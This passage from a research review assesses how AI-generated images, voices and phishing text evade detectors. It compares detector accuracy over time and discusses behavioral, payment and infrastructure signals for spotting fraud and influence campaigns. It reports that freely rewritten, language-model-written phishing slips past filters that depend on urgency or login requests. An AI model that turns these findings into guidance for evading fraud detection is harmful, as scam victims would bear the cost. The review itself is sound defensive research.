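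A better sign of deception is a contradiction between who an account claims to be and who runs it. OpenAI found a Facebook page that gave an editorial address in Argentina, although Facebook listed its managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. An activist group that posts in unison under its own name has no such contradiction. (Some activists have good reasons to hide their location, so even this evidence needs a human to assess it.)

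### Signals that are harder to change

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) reports that coordinated accounts already vary their posting times and imitate the language of genuine communities. It proposes looking for changes in an account's behavior over time. This could expose bought or hijacked accounts, such as a page that switches from posting about farming to posting about Kenyan politics. But an account that has kept one AI-written persona since its creation may show no change.

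Shared infrastructure, such as websites, servers and page managers, takes more effort to replace than wording does, but AI may narrow that difference. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Russian-speaking hackers who used AI to choose and register web domains and set up the servers behind them. The hackers were spies, but an influence operation could automate the same work.

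Payment routes are probably the most durable signal for fraud, because scammers have to collect money somewhere. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, an AI chatbot and human operators sent victims varied, personal messages, but each victim eventually had to make a series of growing payments by bank transfer or digital wallet. A bank that sees many unrelated customers paying the same new account has evidence that scammers can't remove by rewording their messages. Scammers can open more accounts, but each one takes time or money to set up and has no payment history to make it look safe. Neither the Telegram test nor the study by Silva and colleagues included payments or infrastructure, so the evidence for these signals comes from investigations, without measured error rates. Political propagandists usually don't ask their audience for money, so investigators of propaganda usually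 lack this evidence.

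## How fast does artifact detection lose accuracy as generators improve?

A scammer can switch to a new generator in minutes, but an artifact detector relies on the traces it learned until its developer retrains it. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026) compares this to malware detection, where new kinds of malware appear after a scanner is already in use.

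### Images on X, 2023 to 2025

The best evidence on how quickly image detectors lose accuracy comes from the social network X. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) built CONVEX, a collection of more than 150,000 misleading posts, each paired with its Community Note, a correction that other users write and rate. They used the notes to help sort the images and videos into AI-generated, edited and miscaptioned (genuine, but presented in a misleading context).

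The test ran six detectors on the 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of miscaptioned images from the same years. Three of the detectors, RINE, B-Free and SPAI, specialize in synthetic images. The other three are general vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text and can consider what an image shows as well as its fine texture. None of the six was retrained during the test. The table compares four of them on images from the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2025.

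| Detector | TPR, early 2023 | TPR, late 2025 | Share of TPR lost | FPR, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% | 47% | 30.5% |
| B-Free | 70.7% | 41.7% | 41% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 (general) | 82.2% | 62.2% | 24% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general) | 61.1% | 45.7% | 25% | 21.2% |

If the decline was steady, RINE caught about 23% fewer AI images each year, and Gemma 3 about 11% fewer. The practical loss is larger because these detectors also flagged many genuine images. Their FPRs changed little over the period, so the gap between TPR and FPR shrank from about 44 percentage points to 9 for RINE, and from 51 to 31 for Gemma 3. By late 2025, RINE was only slightly more likely to flag an AI image than a genuine one.

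None of the six did well overall. The most accurate, GPT-5-mini, classified 69.9% of the images correctly, with a true positive rate of 55% and a false positive rate of 15%. The three general models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Software assigned most of the labels, and Chrysidis and colleagues acknowledge that some are wrong. When they checked 100 of the AI-generated images by hand, they agreed with 91% of the labels. A constant error rate would lower the measured TPR but would not make it fall over time. They also warn that the general models' training data may have included some of the test images, or similar ones. This would presumably help the models most with older images, so it could exaggerate the decline. Gemma 3 has a further advantage because the researchers also used it to label the collection.

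The collection contains only fakes that somebody noticed and wrote a note about, so the detectors may miss even more of the AI images on X than these figures suggest. One of the researchers helped develop both RINE and SPAI, and so had no obvious reason to make them look bad.

A more basic problem is that subjects and styles changed along with the generators, as they do in any comparison across years. The stable false positive rate is some evidence that X's handling of images did not cause the decline, since harsher compression would probably have changed the scores of genuine images too. But a change in what the AI images show could still have caused it.

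Thakur and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of changing the generator. They used software to describe human artworks, then gave the descriptions to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which produced 10,000 images in the same ten art styles. They tested five detectors trained on images from two older generators. The detectors did well on images from those generators but mistook many of the new ones for human art. As on X, misses increased while false alarms remained low.

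This pattern fits detectors that treat anything without a familiar trace as genuine. It also makes their loss of accuracy hard to notice, because people complain when a platform wrongly labels their photographs, but usually nobody reports a fake that the detector missed.

Even a perfect detector of AI images would miss most of the misleading posts in CONVEX. Of the image posts, 60.2% used genuine pictures in a misleading context and only 16.3% used AI-generated ones. For video, the shares were 75.6% and 12.8%. The number of AI-generated posts is rising, though, and AI images were about 1.6 times as common among the most viral image posts as among image posts in general.

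### Old speech detectors and new voices

Frozen speech detectors also do badly on recent generators. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight of them on English and Spanish speech from ten synthesis systems, most of them released in 2025. Seven of the systems turn text into speech, and three convert one person's voice into another's. The best detector had an EER of 28.98%, and four of the eight had EERs of 47% or more, close to or worse than guessing. The wav2vec 2.0 detector from 2022 had an EER below 1% on older synthetic speech.

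Error rates varied widely between generators, which the averages don't show. No detector had an EER below 41% on Seed-VC, a voice-conversion system. ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker-recognition model that Sharma and Wang adapted for the test, had an EER of 10.2% on one text-to-speech system but 62.7% on a voice converter. A buyer who tested it only on the first system would greatly underestimate its error rate on the second.

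A flaw affects most of the test's clips. Sharma and Wang compressed the synthetic clips, added noise to them or changed their speed to imitate real-world conditions, but they don't describe doing the same to the genuine clips. When they added strong white noise, the best detector's EER improved from 26.7% to 17.4%, possibly because the detector reacted to the noise itself. After MP3 compression, its EER rose to 48.4%. The results on unaltered clips are therefore more informative, but still poor, with EERs from 26.7% to 54.4%. The test also includes no older generators for comparison, so it can't show how quickly the detectors' performance declined.

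### Detectors that developers keep updating

Commercial speech detectors do much better on a leaderboard run by Podonos, which keeps its test labels private. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) describe the October 2026 results in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. They work for Neural Defend, the company in first place, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison.

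The test consists of 4,524 short English clips, half of them genuine and half from about 25 speech generators. Of the 28 detectors on the leaderboard, 13 classified at least 95% of the clips correctly. Eleven of the 28 are available to download, and nine of those scored between 48% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows a selection of the detectors.

| Detector | Accuracy | Genuine clips flagged | Fakes missed |
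|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Pindrop | 95.1% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 83.5% | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | 71.3% | 53.7% | 3.6% |
| AST (downloadable) | 56.8% | 69.0% | 17.4% |
| AASIST (downloadable) | 48.2% | 52.6% | 51.1% |

Reality Defender's figures cover only the 83% of clips that it accepted. It rejected every clip shorter than 1.5 seconds, among others.

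These results don't contradict Sharma and Wang's, because most of the older downloadable detectors fail in both tests. For example, an AST detector trained on the ASVspoof 5 dataset had the best EER in VoxENES, but a version with the same design and training data flagged 69% of genuine speech at its default threshold in the Podonos test. An EER can make a detector look more useful than it is, because researchers find the best-balanced threshold after seeing the test results, whereas someone who installs a detector has to choose the threshold beforehand.

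The commercial detectors' success is good evidence that recent synthetic speech still contains detectable traces, but the test conditions favor the detectors. The genuine speech comes from three public collections, so developers could have trained their detectors on the same recordings. Most companies now run their own detectors and send Podonos the predictions. Each company sees its score before deciding whether to publish it, so weak results may be missing.

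An accuracy of 95% may also be too low for screening calls. If one call in 1,000 used a synthetic voice, only about 1.5% of flagged calls would be synthetic with Pindrop's error rates on this test. With ARCAS's rates, about half would be, although that estimate depends on two or three false alarms among 2,262 genuine clips.

### An image detector tested on newer generators

Newer image detectors can also recognize output from generators absent from their training data. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) built one called FOX from DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabeled images to give similar results for different views of the same picture. They adjusted a small part of the model on labeled real and fake images, saved several versions during training, and kept the one that did best on Chameleon,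 a separate image collection.

Three versions of the detector all had an AUC of 0.999 on images like those in the training set, but their AUCs ranged from 0.950 to 0.997 on the separate collection, which came from five unfamiliar generators. A developer who tested only on familiar images could not have told which version would work best on images from new generators.

The final FOX detector had a mean AUC of 0.961 on 33 generators that were absent from its training data. Fourteen of these, including Midjourney v7, GPT-Image-2 and the video generator Veo 3, came out after Chameleon's release in December 2024. On those 14, FOX had a mean AUC of 0.934. The next-best detector, SIDA, averaged about 0.917 without retraining. The best detector that the researchers retrained on the same data as FOX was a version of B-Free, which averaged 0.888.

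FOX is the best counterexample to the decline on X, but it doesn't show that a detector can go two years without retraining. The researchers built FOX in 2026, so the test measures how well a new detector handles unfamiliar generators, some of them recent. To measure how much accuracy FOX loses over two years, researchers would have to repeat the test with generators from 2028.

A detector with a high AUC can also misclassify many images if its threshold is badly placed. On images from Adobe's Firefly generator, FOX had an AUC of 0.900, so it usually gave fakes higher scores than genuine photographs, but at its fixed threshold it classified only 58.7% of the images correctly. An operator could correct this by moving the threshold, but only after collecting labeled examples from the new generator.

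### Old detectors or missing traces?

A detector may fail on a new generator because it relies on the wrong traces or because no usable traces remain. Retraining can solve only the first problem. Most of the evidence suggests the first problem has been the main one so far, although a generator could in theory leave no trace at all.

FOX did worst on images from FLUX.2 Klein, where its AUC was 0.536, close to guessing. DeFake, an older detector, reached 0.865 on the same images. RINE scored 0.119, meaning that it rated a genuine photograph as more likely to be fake than a FLUX.2 image in about 88% of comparisons. Every detector would have scored close to 0.5 if the two kinds of image had been impossible to tell apart, so RINE detected a real difference but scored it in the wrong direction. That difference may not come entirely from the generator, because the genuine photographs came from older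 collections such as ImageNet and may also differ from the FLUX.2 images in size, compression or subject.

Retraining experiments provide more direct evidence. In *AUDETER*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) retrained three speech detectors on clips from five text-to-speech systems and five vocoders, then tested the detectors on other synthesis systems and a different source of genuine speech.

| Detector | EER before retraining | EER after retraining |
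|---|---|---|
| XLR+SLS | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| XLR+R+A | 29.2% | 2.1% |
| RawNet2 | 33.2% | 28.4% |

The first two detectors improved greatly without a change in design, so the unfamiliar speech must have contained usable traces. Both build on a large speech model already trained on many recordings. RawNet2, a smaller network without that earlier training, improved much less, which suggests that new training data is not enough for every detector.

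Results for image detectors are similarly mixed. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues retrained RINE on newer images, its mean AUC on the 33 generators rose from 0.581 to 0.856. Retraining made almost no difference to B-Free, which already had an AUC of 0.922.

Retraining can also make a detector less accurate on data it used to handle well. After Wang and colleagues trained XLR+SLS on their full range of synthesis systems, its EER on DFADD, another speech dataset, rose from 7.5% to 22.8%. They suspected that a few systems with very distinctive traces dominated the training, so the detector relied too little on subtler signs that many systems share.

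To solve this, they trained the detector in two stages. They first left out the two systems with the most distinctive traces, then added them while using a copy of the earlier detector to limit how much the new one could change. For XLR+R+A, this reduced the average EER on three outside datasets from 14.5% to 7.1%, but it slightly raised the EER on the researchers' own dataset.

When a detector loses accuracy because the genuine material has changed, the loss can also be mistaken for the effect of new generators. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained detectors on genuine speech from volunteers and synthetic speech from a single system, SparkTTS. Across the same text-to-speech systems, the average EER was 10.0% when the genuine test speech came from similar volunteer recordings, but 48.2% when it came from recordings of the US Congress. A company that trains a detector on podcasts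 and uses it on customer calls could therefore see accuracy fall sharply before any new generator appears.

### Clean files and shared posts

Much of the encouraging evidence comes from clean files, while the clearest decline appears in images from social media. At a fixed threshold, the detector B-Free correctly classified 87.1% of images in the FOX study but only 62.4% of images from X. The two tests used different generators and photographs, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to compression.

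Liu and colleagues' test is a better measure of the effect of sharing because it used the same images before and after they were shared. Even their own detector, REM, lost about 7 points of accuracy. Sharing and aging are therefore separate problems that can both affect the same detector, and retraining on clean images from the latest generators would address only aging.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues also tested FOX after compression, shrinking, blurring and added noise. Unlike Sharma and Wang, they applied each change to both the genuine and the synthetic images, so a detector could not score well just by detecting the damage. FOX was much more robust than the detectors they compared it with. But an image on social media may go through several of these changes in a row, as images did in Liu and colleagues' test.

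For speech, the most important missing evidence concerns phone calls. Podonos has prepared two telephone versions of its test, which use the same kinds of compression as landlines, mobile networks and internet calls, but no detector's results on them were public as of the October release. Wang and colleagues simulated a telephone effect, which raised the EERs of their two best retrained detectors by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points, and that of the original XLR+SLS by 7.3 points. This is encouraging, but one simulated effect is a much easier test than the varied conditions of real phone networks.

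### Can people tell?

People sometimes notice synthetic media that older software misses. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) showed 271 people silent five-second videos and ran ten detectors from 2018 to 2023 on the same clips. The detectors' mean AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, compared with 0.93 for people. The largest difference was on videos from the generator AniFaceDiff, where no detector exceeded 0.56 but people reached 0.99. Those videos still had visible flaws that the detectors could not use.

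However, the comparison gives people an advantage. Each participant rated 20 videos on a five-point scale, and Hasan and colleagues averaged the ratings from about 17 people for each video. Averaging cancels many individual mistakes, so someone watching alone would probably do worse. Even the averaged ratings identified fewer than half of the fakes from the group of generators that the researchers consider the most advanced.

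In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether English speech clips were real or fake. The fakes came from 138 synthesis systems. In a similar game in 2021, 472 people had judged speech from 13 older systems. Between the two studies, accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

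Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech, but no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. Their figures only partly support this. If listeners had only become more suspicious, they would have labeled more clips of both kinds as fake and so caught more fakes. Under a standard statistical model of such judgments, the increase in false alarms should have raised accuracy on fakes to about 80% if listeners could still distinguish real and synthetic speech as well as in 2021. Accuracy on fakes stayed near 71%, so distinguishing them has become harder too.

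Some of the change may also come from the choice of genuine clips. At least two of the three sources in the newer study did not exist in 2021, and their recordings may sound less natural or be lower in quality. The participants were volunteers on a public website, so the two groups may also differ.

Accuracy on fakes, though stable overall, also differed between generators. People recognized 75.4% of fakes from an older type of speech generator, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are easy for a scammer to use. Accuracy improved a little with practice, from an average of 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after more than 15, but people saw the correct answer after every clip, which doesn't happen on a real call.

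Müller and Choong's own detector classified 94.5% of the clips correctly, far better than the listeners did. But it was trained partly on public data, and the test clips came from public collections, so it may have had an advantage that it would lose on an unfamiliar generator. Its accuracy was lowest, at 83.7%, on speech from systems built on language models.

These listeners did not face a caller asking for money. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closer by asking 22 people to judge 16 openings of scam calls. Two actors and two synthetic voices read the same four scripts, which covered bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize. Each script had a calm and an urgent version.

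The participants were right only 37.5% of the time. Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than chance, but they counted every "unsure" answer as wrong, so 50% is not a fair comparison. Their more useful analysis found that people were about as likely to call a human voice AI as to call an AI voice AI, so they had almost no ability to tell the two apart. Most listeners misjudged six of the eight synthetic clips as human, and listeners often mistook human clips for AI. The study had too few voices and listeners to establish how well people do in general.

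The listeners' explanations help show why they did so badly. Many treated pauses, stumbles and filler words such as "um" as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had written these into the scripts for both the actors and the synthetic voices. Others distrusted voices that sounded too smooth, or assumed a bank would use an automated system. All 16 clips were scam calls, so even a listener who correctly identified a human voice was hearing a scam.

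## How well does content detection hold up against AI-written persuasion?

A scammer can switch to a new voice generator without changing the script, but a language model can reword a phishing email (one that tricks people into giving away passwords or money) until no familiar phrase remains, while keeping the request for a password. A detector that learned the old phrases will probably miss the new version, but one that recognizes the request may still catch it.

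### Ten phishing detectors

In *SoK*, a review of 56 papers on AI-written phishing, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025, updated August 2026) ran the broadest test of content detectors used without retraining. They tested five academic and five industrial detectors on human-written and AI-written messages, avoiding collections that the detectors' developers had reported using for training.

Their main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

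MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of phishing messages the detector flags and FN is the number it misses, while FP is the number of harmless messages it flags and TN is the number it lets through. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a detector that does worse than guessing scores below 0.

A detector that flags 900 of 1,000 phishing messages and 50 of 1,000 harmless ones has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.85. If the test has 99,000 harmless messages instead and the detector still flags 5% of them, its MCC drops to 0.36. Two MCCs are therefore comparable only if the tests contain similar shares of phishing.

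Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on the AI-written collections. SecureNet, the best on human-written messages, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The exception, Email Agent, rose from 0.22 to 0.27, which is still poor. These figures don't prove that AI writing caused the decline, because the human-written and AI-written messages came from different collections. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and two better-controlled tests in their paper partly solve the problem.

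### Changing only the rewriting

In one of these tests, software rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways. One method mainly replaced words with synonyms, another followed fixed rules, and the third let a language model rewrite more freely. Since the originals were the same, the rewriting must have caused any difference in how many messages the detectors caught, and the differences were statistically significant. The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficients (MCCs) of six detectors for two of the methods.

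| Detector | Synonyms | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Email Agent | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| XGBoost | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The three detectors that did best on the synonym versions, which an operator would have chosen on the basis of that test, all lost a lot of accuracy when the rewriting was freer. ScamLLM fell to the level of guessing, although its developers built it to screen the prompts that people give to chatbots. SpamAssassin, a long-established email filter, improved, and the paper doesn't explain why.

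### Changing only the generator

The other controlled test kept the prompts and procedure fixed and changed only the language model that wrote the phishing messages. Of these studies, it comes closest to isolating generator shift in text. The MCCs of five detectors were as follows.

| Detector | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Claude | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
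| PhishingV3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| ScamLLM | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Email Agent | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| XGBoost | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Someone who tested PhishingV3 on every generator except DeepSeek would have expected an MCC of about 0.5 and not foreseen its failure on DeepSeek. SecureNet was the best of the five detectors on Llama and Ministral but worse than ScamLLM on the other four generators. The test does not compare older and newer versions of the same model, so it can't show whether detection gets steadily harder as models improve.

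SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing messages written by DeepSeek, while XGBoost, which analyzes writing style, caught 87.8%. Yet both had a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of about 0.20. If the test contained equal numbers of phishing and harmless messages, SecureNet must have flagged almost none of the harmless messages, and XGBoost must have flagged about 72% of them.

Different language models wrote different scripts from the same prompts. GPT-5.4 included a direct instruction about a link or web page in 37% of its messages, and Gemini did so in 84%. The share of messages that asked the reader to click or open something ranged from 23% to 60%. Switching to a new language model therefore changes some of the content that a content detector relies on.

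### Cues that disappear

To find out what the detectors relied on, Chen and colleagues compared messages that both SecureNet and PhishingV3 caught with messages that only SecureNet caught. For all five generators they analyzed, the messages PhishingV3 missed were 23 to 41 percentage points less likely to express urgency. They also contained fewer requests to log in or submit information. Conversational style made no significant difference.

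The freely rewritten messages followed the same pattern. Those that SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed were 36 to 38 points less likely to mention a login or an account than those they caught. Both detectors apparently depend on phishing messages containing explicit requests. Detecting such requests comes closer to assessing meaning than matching a list of suspicious words does, but a message can lead someone to a fake login page without mentioning a login.

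Persuasion tactics were an even less reliable clue. The researchers used software to score every message for 21 combinations of Cialdini's principles, such as authority together with liking. In human-written messages, every combination scored modestly higher in phishing than in harmless mail, equivalent to AUCs of about 0.55 to 0.65. In AI-written messages, only two combinations scored significantly higher in phishing, with AUCs of about 0.52. Twelve scored slightly higher in harmless messages, and seven showed no significant difference.

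The tactics became more common in AI-written phishing, but for most combinations they increased even more in harmless AI-written messages. The typical score for liking, for example, rose by 0.70 in phishing and 0.81 in harmless mail. Language models seem to write warmly and persuasively whatever the purpose, so an honest company that drafts its customer emails with AI will use many of the same tactics as a scammer.

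This is a serious problem for Ho and colleagues' rule, which looks for at least two influence tactics that intensify together. Finding two tactics in one email now barely helps to tell whether it is phishing. The result does not test the rest of their proposal, since a single email can't show how a sender reacts when asked for proof.

### Do language models cope better with rewriting?

A general-purpose language model should be harder to fool with new wording, because it can consider what the sender wants the reader to do. Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Next-Generation Phishing* with 400 phishing and 400 legitimate emails from public collections. They had GPT-4o rewrite the phishing emails using two methods, and the table shows results for the method that usually lowered accuracy more.

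| Detector | Accuracy on original emails | Accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| *Email filters* | | |
| Proofpoint | 95.9% | 93.0% |
| Gmail | 97.9% | 92.0% |
| SpamAssassin | 96.8% | 89.8% |
| *Classifiers based on word frequencies* | | |
| Naive Bayes | 95.4% | 88.9% |
| Logistic regression | 96.8% | 88.5% |
| Support vector machine | 96.1% | 87.1% |
| *Language models* | | |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 94.9% |
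| Llama 3 | 98.5% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 98.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.4% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 96.0% | 86.6% |

Accuracy fell by only about half as much as phishing detection, because half of the emails were legitimate and did not change. A six-point fall in accuracy means the share of phishing the detector caught fell by about 12 percentage points. For Gemini 1.5, the share missed rose by about 19 points.

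The language models and the email filters each lost 5.3 points of accuracy on average, while the word-frequency classifiers lost 7.9. The three best language models remained more accurate than any other detector, but Gemini lost the most accuracy of all. A model can evidently understand a message and still base its decision on the wrong part of it.

Llama 3, for example, classified an email about a full mailbox as phishing, partly because the email created urgency and panic. It classified the rewritten email as legitimate because the link was convenient and the message lacked urgency. Both versions were meant to get the recipient to follow the same kind of link. Llama 3 treated tone as the main evidence, much as a keyword filter might.

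When Afane and colleagues added rewritten emails to the training data, the three simple classifiers became 10 to 13 percentage points more accurate on rewritten phishing, and the support vector machine reached 94.4%. But that test contained only phishing, so a classifier could have improved by flagging more emails of every kind. The rewritten training emails also came from the same kind of process as the test emails, and a scammer who uses another model or method may produce different wording.

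*Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (Thapa, Chahal and colleagues, 2025) also discusses how rewriting affects detectors, but its evidence on this comes from Afane's study. Its own experiment used older spam and legitimate emails, including the 2007 TREC collection. Simple classifiers trained on part of this data were 95% to 98% accurate on the rest, while small language models without such training were 49% to 81% accurate.

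That comparison favors the classifiers in two ways. They were trained on the same collections that supplied the test emails, and wording is most useful for detection under those conditions. The labels also separated spam from legitimate mail, but the researchers asked the language models whether each email was phishing or a scam. A model that correctly recognized an annoying advertisement as neither would have been marked wrong. Still, the classifiers processed emails in a tiny fraction of the time, which shows why operators still use simple ones.

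Rewriting could also make a scam less effective if scammers have to remove the pressure from a message to get it past a filter. Afane and colleagues expect the opposite, because a calm, professional email looks more trustworthy, but they did not test this on people. Chen and colleagues note that few studies of AI-written phishing measure whether anyone clicks, discloses information or pays.

### Asking fixed questions about an email

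Llama 3's mistake suggests that a detector should be required to consider several aspects of a message instead of being left to select them. *Prompted Contextual Vectors for Spear-Phishing Detection* (Nahmias, Engelberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that applies this approach to spear-phishing, which targets a particular person or organization.

1. Three language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro) read an email and answer seven fixed questions about it. Each answer is a probability between 0 and 1.
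2. The system combines the answers into a list of 21 numbers that describes the email.
3. A simple classifier finds the five emails in its training data with the most similar answers. If at least three of them are phishing, it classifies the new email as phishing.

Three of the questions are about pressure or charm: whether the email conveys urgency, flatters the recipient or threatens consequences. The others are about whether it contains a suspicious link, looks like marketing, mentions suspiciously specific personal details, or asks the recipient to update an account or sign a document through a link. No single answer decides the result. For example, a marketing email may be urgent and flattering, but it will probably resemble other marketing emails more than phishing emails.

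The classifier's phishing examples dated from 1998 to 2022 and included none of the AI-written emails used in the test. The researchers tested it on 999 harmless emails and 333 spear-phishing emails written by an AI system that researched its targets. They also ran the same classifier with embeddings in place of the answers. Embeddings are lists of numbers that language models use to represent a text.

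| Description of the email | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the seven questions | 96% | 5% |
| DistilBERT embedding | 63% | 9% |
| OpenAI ada-002 embedding | 38% | 1% |
| MPNet embedding | 4% | 1% |

Embeddings also represent meaning, so the table doesn't simply show that meaning is a better signal than wording. The more advanced embeddings mainly capture what a text is about. A good spear-phishing email is about ordinary business, so its embedding resembles those of ordinary business emails. The questions focus on what the sender wants from the recipient and how the sender tries to get it. AI-written phishing still had these features in common with phishing from decades earlier.

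This is the best evidence that a frozen content detector can recognize AI-written attacks after learning only from older attacks, but the test was quite favorable to the detector. All 333 emails came from one system, and Nahmias and colleagues wrote some of the questions after seeing what its emails were like. The question about suspiciously specific details fits that system particularly well.

The harmless emails are a bigger concern because more than 80% came from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, long before ChatGPT. The test therefore can't show how often the system would flag a friendly, persuasive email that an honest person wrote with AI. Chen's results on persuasion tactics suggest that it would flag such emails more often, though the questions about links and accounts might reduce this effect. Even with a false positive rate of 5%, only about 16% of flags would be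 correct if 1% of emails were spear-phishing.

The system's errors also show the limits of its questions. It missed one email that looked like a normal business conversation and contained a shortened link. The scores for whether the link was suspicious were 0 from GPT-3.5, 0.5 from GPT-4 and 0.8 from Gemini Pro. The text did not contain enough information to tell, and someone would have had to check where the link led. The system also flagged a harmless newsletter about a software flaw that could make web servers "crash and burn".

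### The same scams in many wordings

Laboratory emails may not vary in the same way as real scams. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* analyzes 175,430 real text-message scams that people posted to Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025, mostly as screenshots. Software grouped the messages by meaning and measured how similar the texts in each group were.

Some scams used almost identical scripts. Fake delivery notices, among the most uniform, differed mainly in the courier's name. A filter could catch such scams by comparing each new message with known scripts, a method called template matching. But according to the study, these fixed scripts made up less than 5% of the collection, and the rest of the scams resembled others in meaning but not in sentence structure.

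A template filter would therefore miss the great majority of these scams, even if it had a copy of every fixed script. A detector that recognizes the underlying story, such as a recruiter who wants an application fee, could in principle cover many wordings at once. The 95% figure is weaker evidence for this second point, because it seems to be only what remained after the researchers set aside the fixed scripts. Some of the largest groups of conversational scams also had fairly low similarity, so two romance scams may have the same goal but little else in common.

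The study can't identify which messages a language model wrote, so the variety is not necessarily due to AI. Much of it comes from conversations that change with the victim's replies. But the variety does mean that template matching was already inadequate for most scams on Reddit, and AI can only make new wordings easier to produce.

The researchers also asked four language models whether each message was a scam. For comparison, they used a public collection of harmless chats.

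| Model | Scams missed | Harmless chats flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 18.8% | Relatively few |
| Mistral Fraud | Fewer than the others | 60.2% |

Llama 3.3's result is good for a model with no special training and a one-line prompt. (Llama 4 Scout, a newer model from the same family, missed more than twice as many scams.) The low false-alarm rate is less convincing, because the harmless texts were conversations about general topics and presumably included few genuine delivery notices or bank alerts, which a real filter is most likely to confuse with scams. Mistral Fraud had the highest false-alarm rate, even though its developer had trained it specifically to detect fraud, using synthetic transcripts.

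Among the conversational scams that these models had trouble with, "wrong number" texts were the hardest to recognize. Scams that depend on a reply grew by about 100% a year in the collection, compared with 57% for scams that rely on a link. Some of that growth may reflect changes in what Reddit users post. If the growth is real, scammers are moving toward the kind of message that content detectors handle worst.

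### Recognizing fraud and recognizing lies

A wrong-number text is a lie, but it doesn't yet ask for anything. Research on lie detection suggests why such messages are hard to identify. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to write arguments for claims such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the claim, whether or not the claim was true.

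This design separates lying from being wrong. Someone who argues that the Earth is flat is deceptive only if they don't believe it. The researchers collected arguments in German and later in both German and English. In the later collections, they asked participants about their beliefs before and after writing, in case writing the argument had convinced them of the claim.

Researchers tested classifiers based on language features, fine-tuned language models, and general models given only instructions. Nearly all performed close to chance on the researchers' own collections. Even with various prompts and examples, the general models averaged an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of only 0.53 to 0.57, where guessing gives about 0.5. One prompt scored 0.73, but mainly because the model labeled everything deceptive. Larger models, including GPT-4o, did not do much better.

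By contrast, a fine-tuned model scored almost 0.8 on one older collection of honest and dishonest opinions. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that such successes depend largely on quirks of the collections, like stylistic patterns that happen to match the labels. Their best evidence is that the supposed signs of lying, including fewer first-person pronouns and less detail, differed between collections and had almost no relation to deception in their own collection.

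The experiment may make lying look harder to detect than it usually is. The participants had little at stake, and arguing for an assigned claim about watermelon seeds is quite different from inventing an alibi. The models are also old. But a better model can't solve the basic problem in the design, because a believer and a nonbeliever could write the same text.

Fraud is often easier to detect than insincere argument because the detector doesn't need to know what the writer believes. An email that asks for a password, or a stranger who promises to double a cryptocurrency deposit, is dangerous whatever the sender believes. A victim who sincerely recommends a fake investment to a friend is not lying, but a detector should still flag the message. The scores above are consistent with this, since several detectors caught most phishing but almost none could identify insincere arguments. But no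 study has tested the same models on both tasks with comparable texts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The advantage also disappears when an honest sender might make the same request. A supplier that has changed banks and an impostor posing as that supplier can send identical emails, and only outside information can distinguish them. Topcuoglu and colleagues ran into the same limit when annotators could not classify 29% of the texts.

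Unlike phishing, political propaganda often contains no request, and the person who shares it may believe every word. A content detector can look for pressure or check factual claims against reliable sources, but a claim's accuracy doesn't reveal the intent behind it, because people make honest mistakes and covert campaigns can use true claims. Velutharambath and colleagues found that language models often treated factual accuracy as a sign of sincerity, even when the prompt told them to give more weight to intent.

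## Why might one kind of signal outlast the other, and what does combining them gain?

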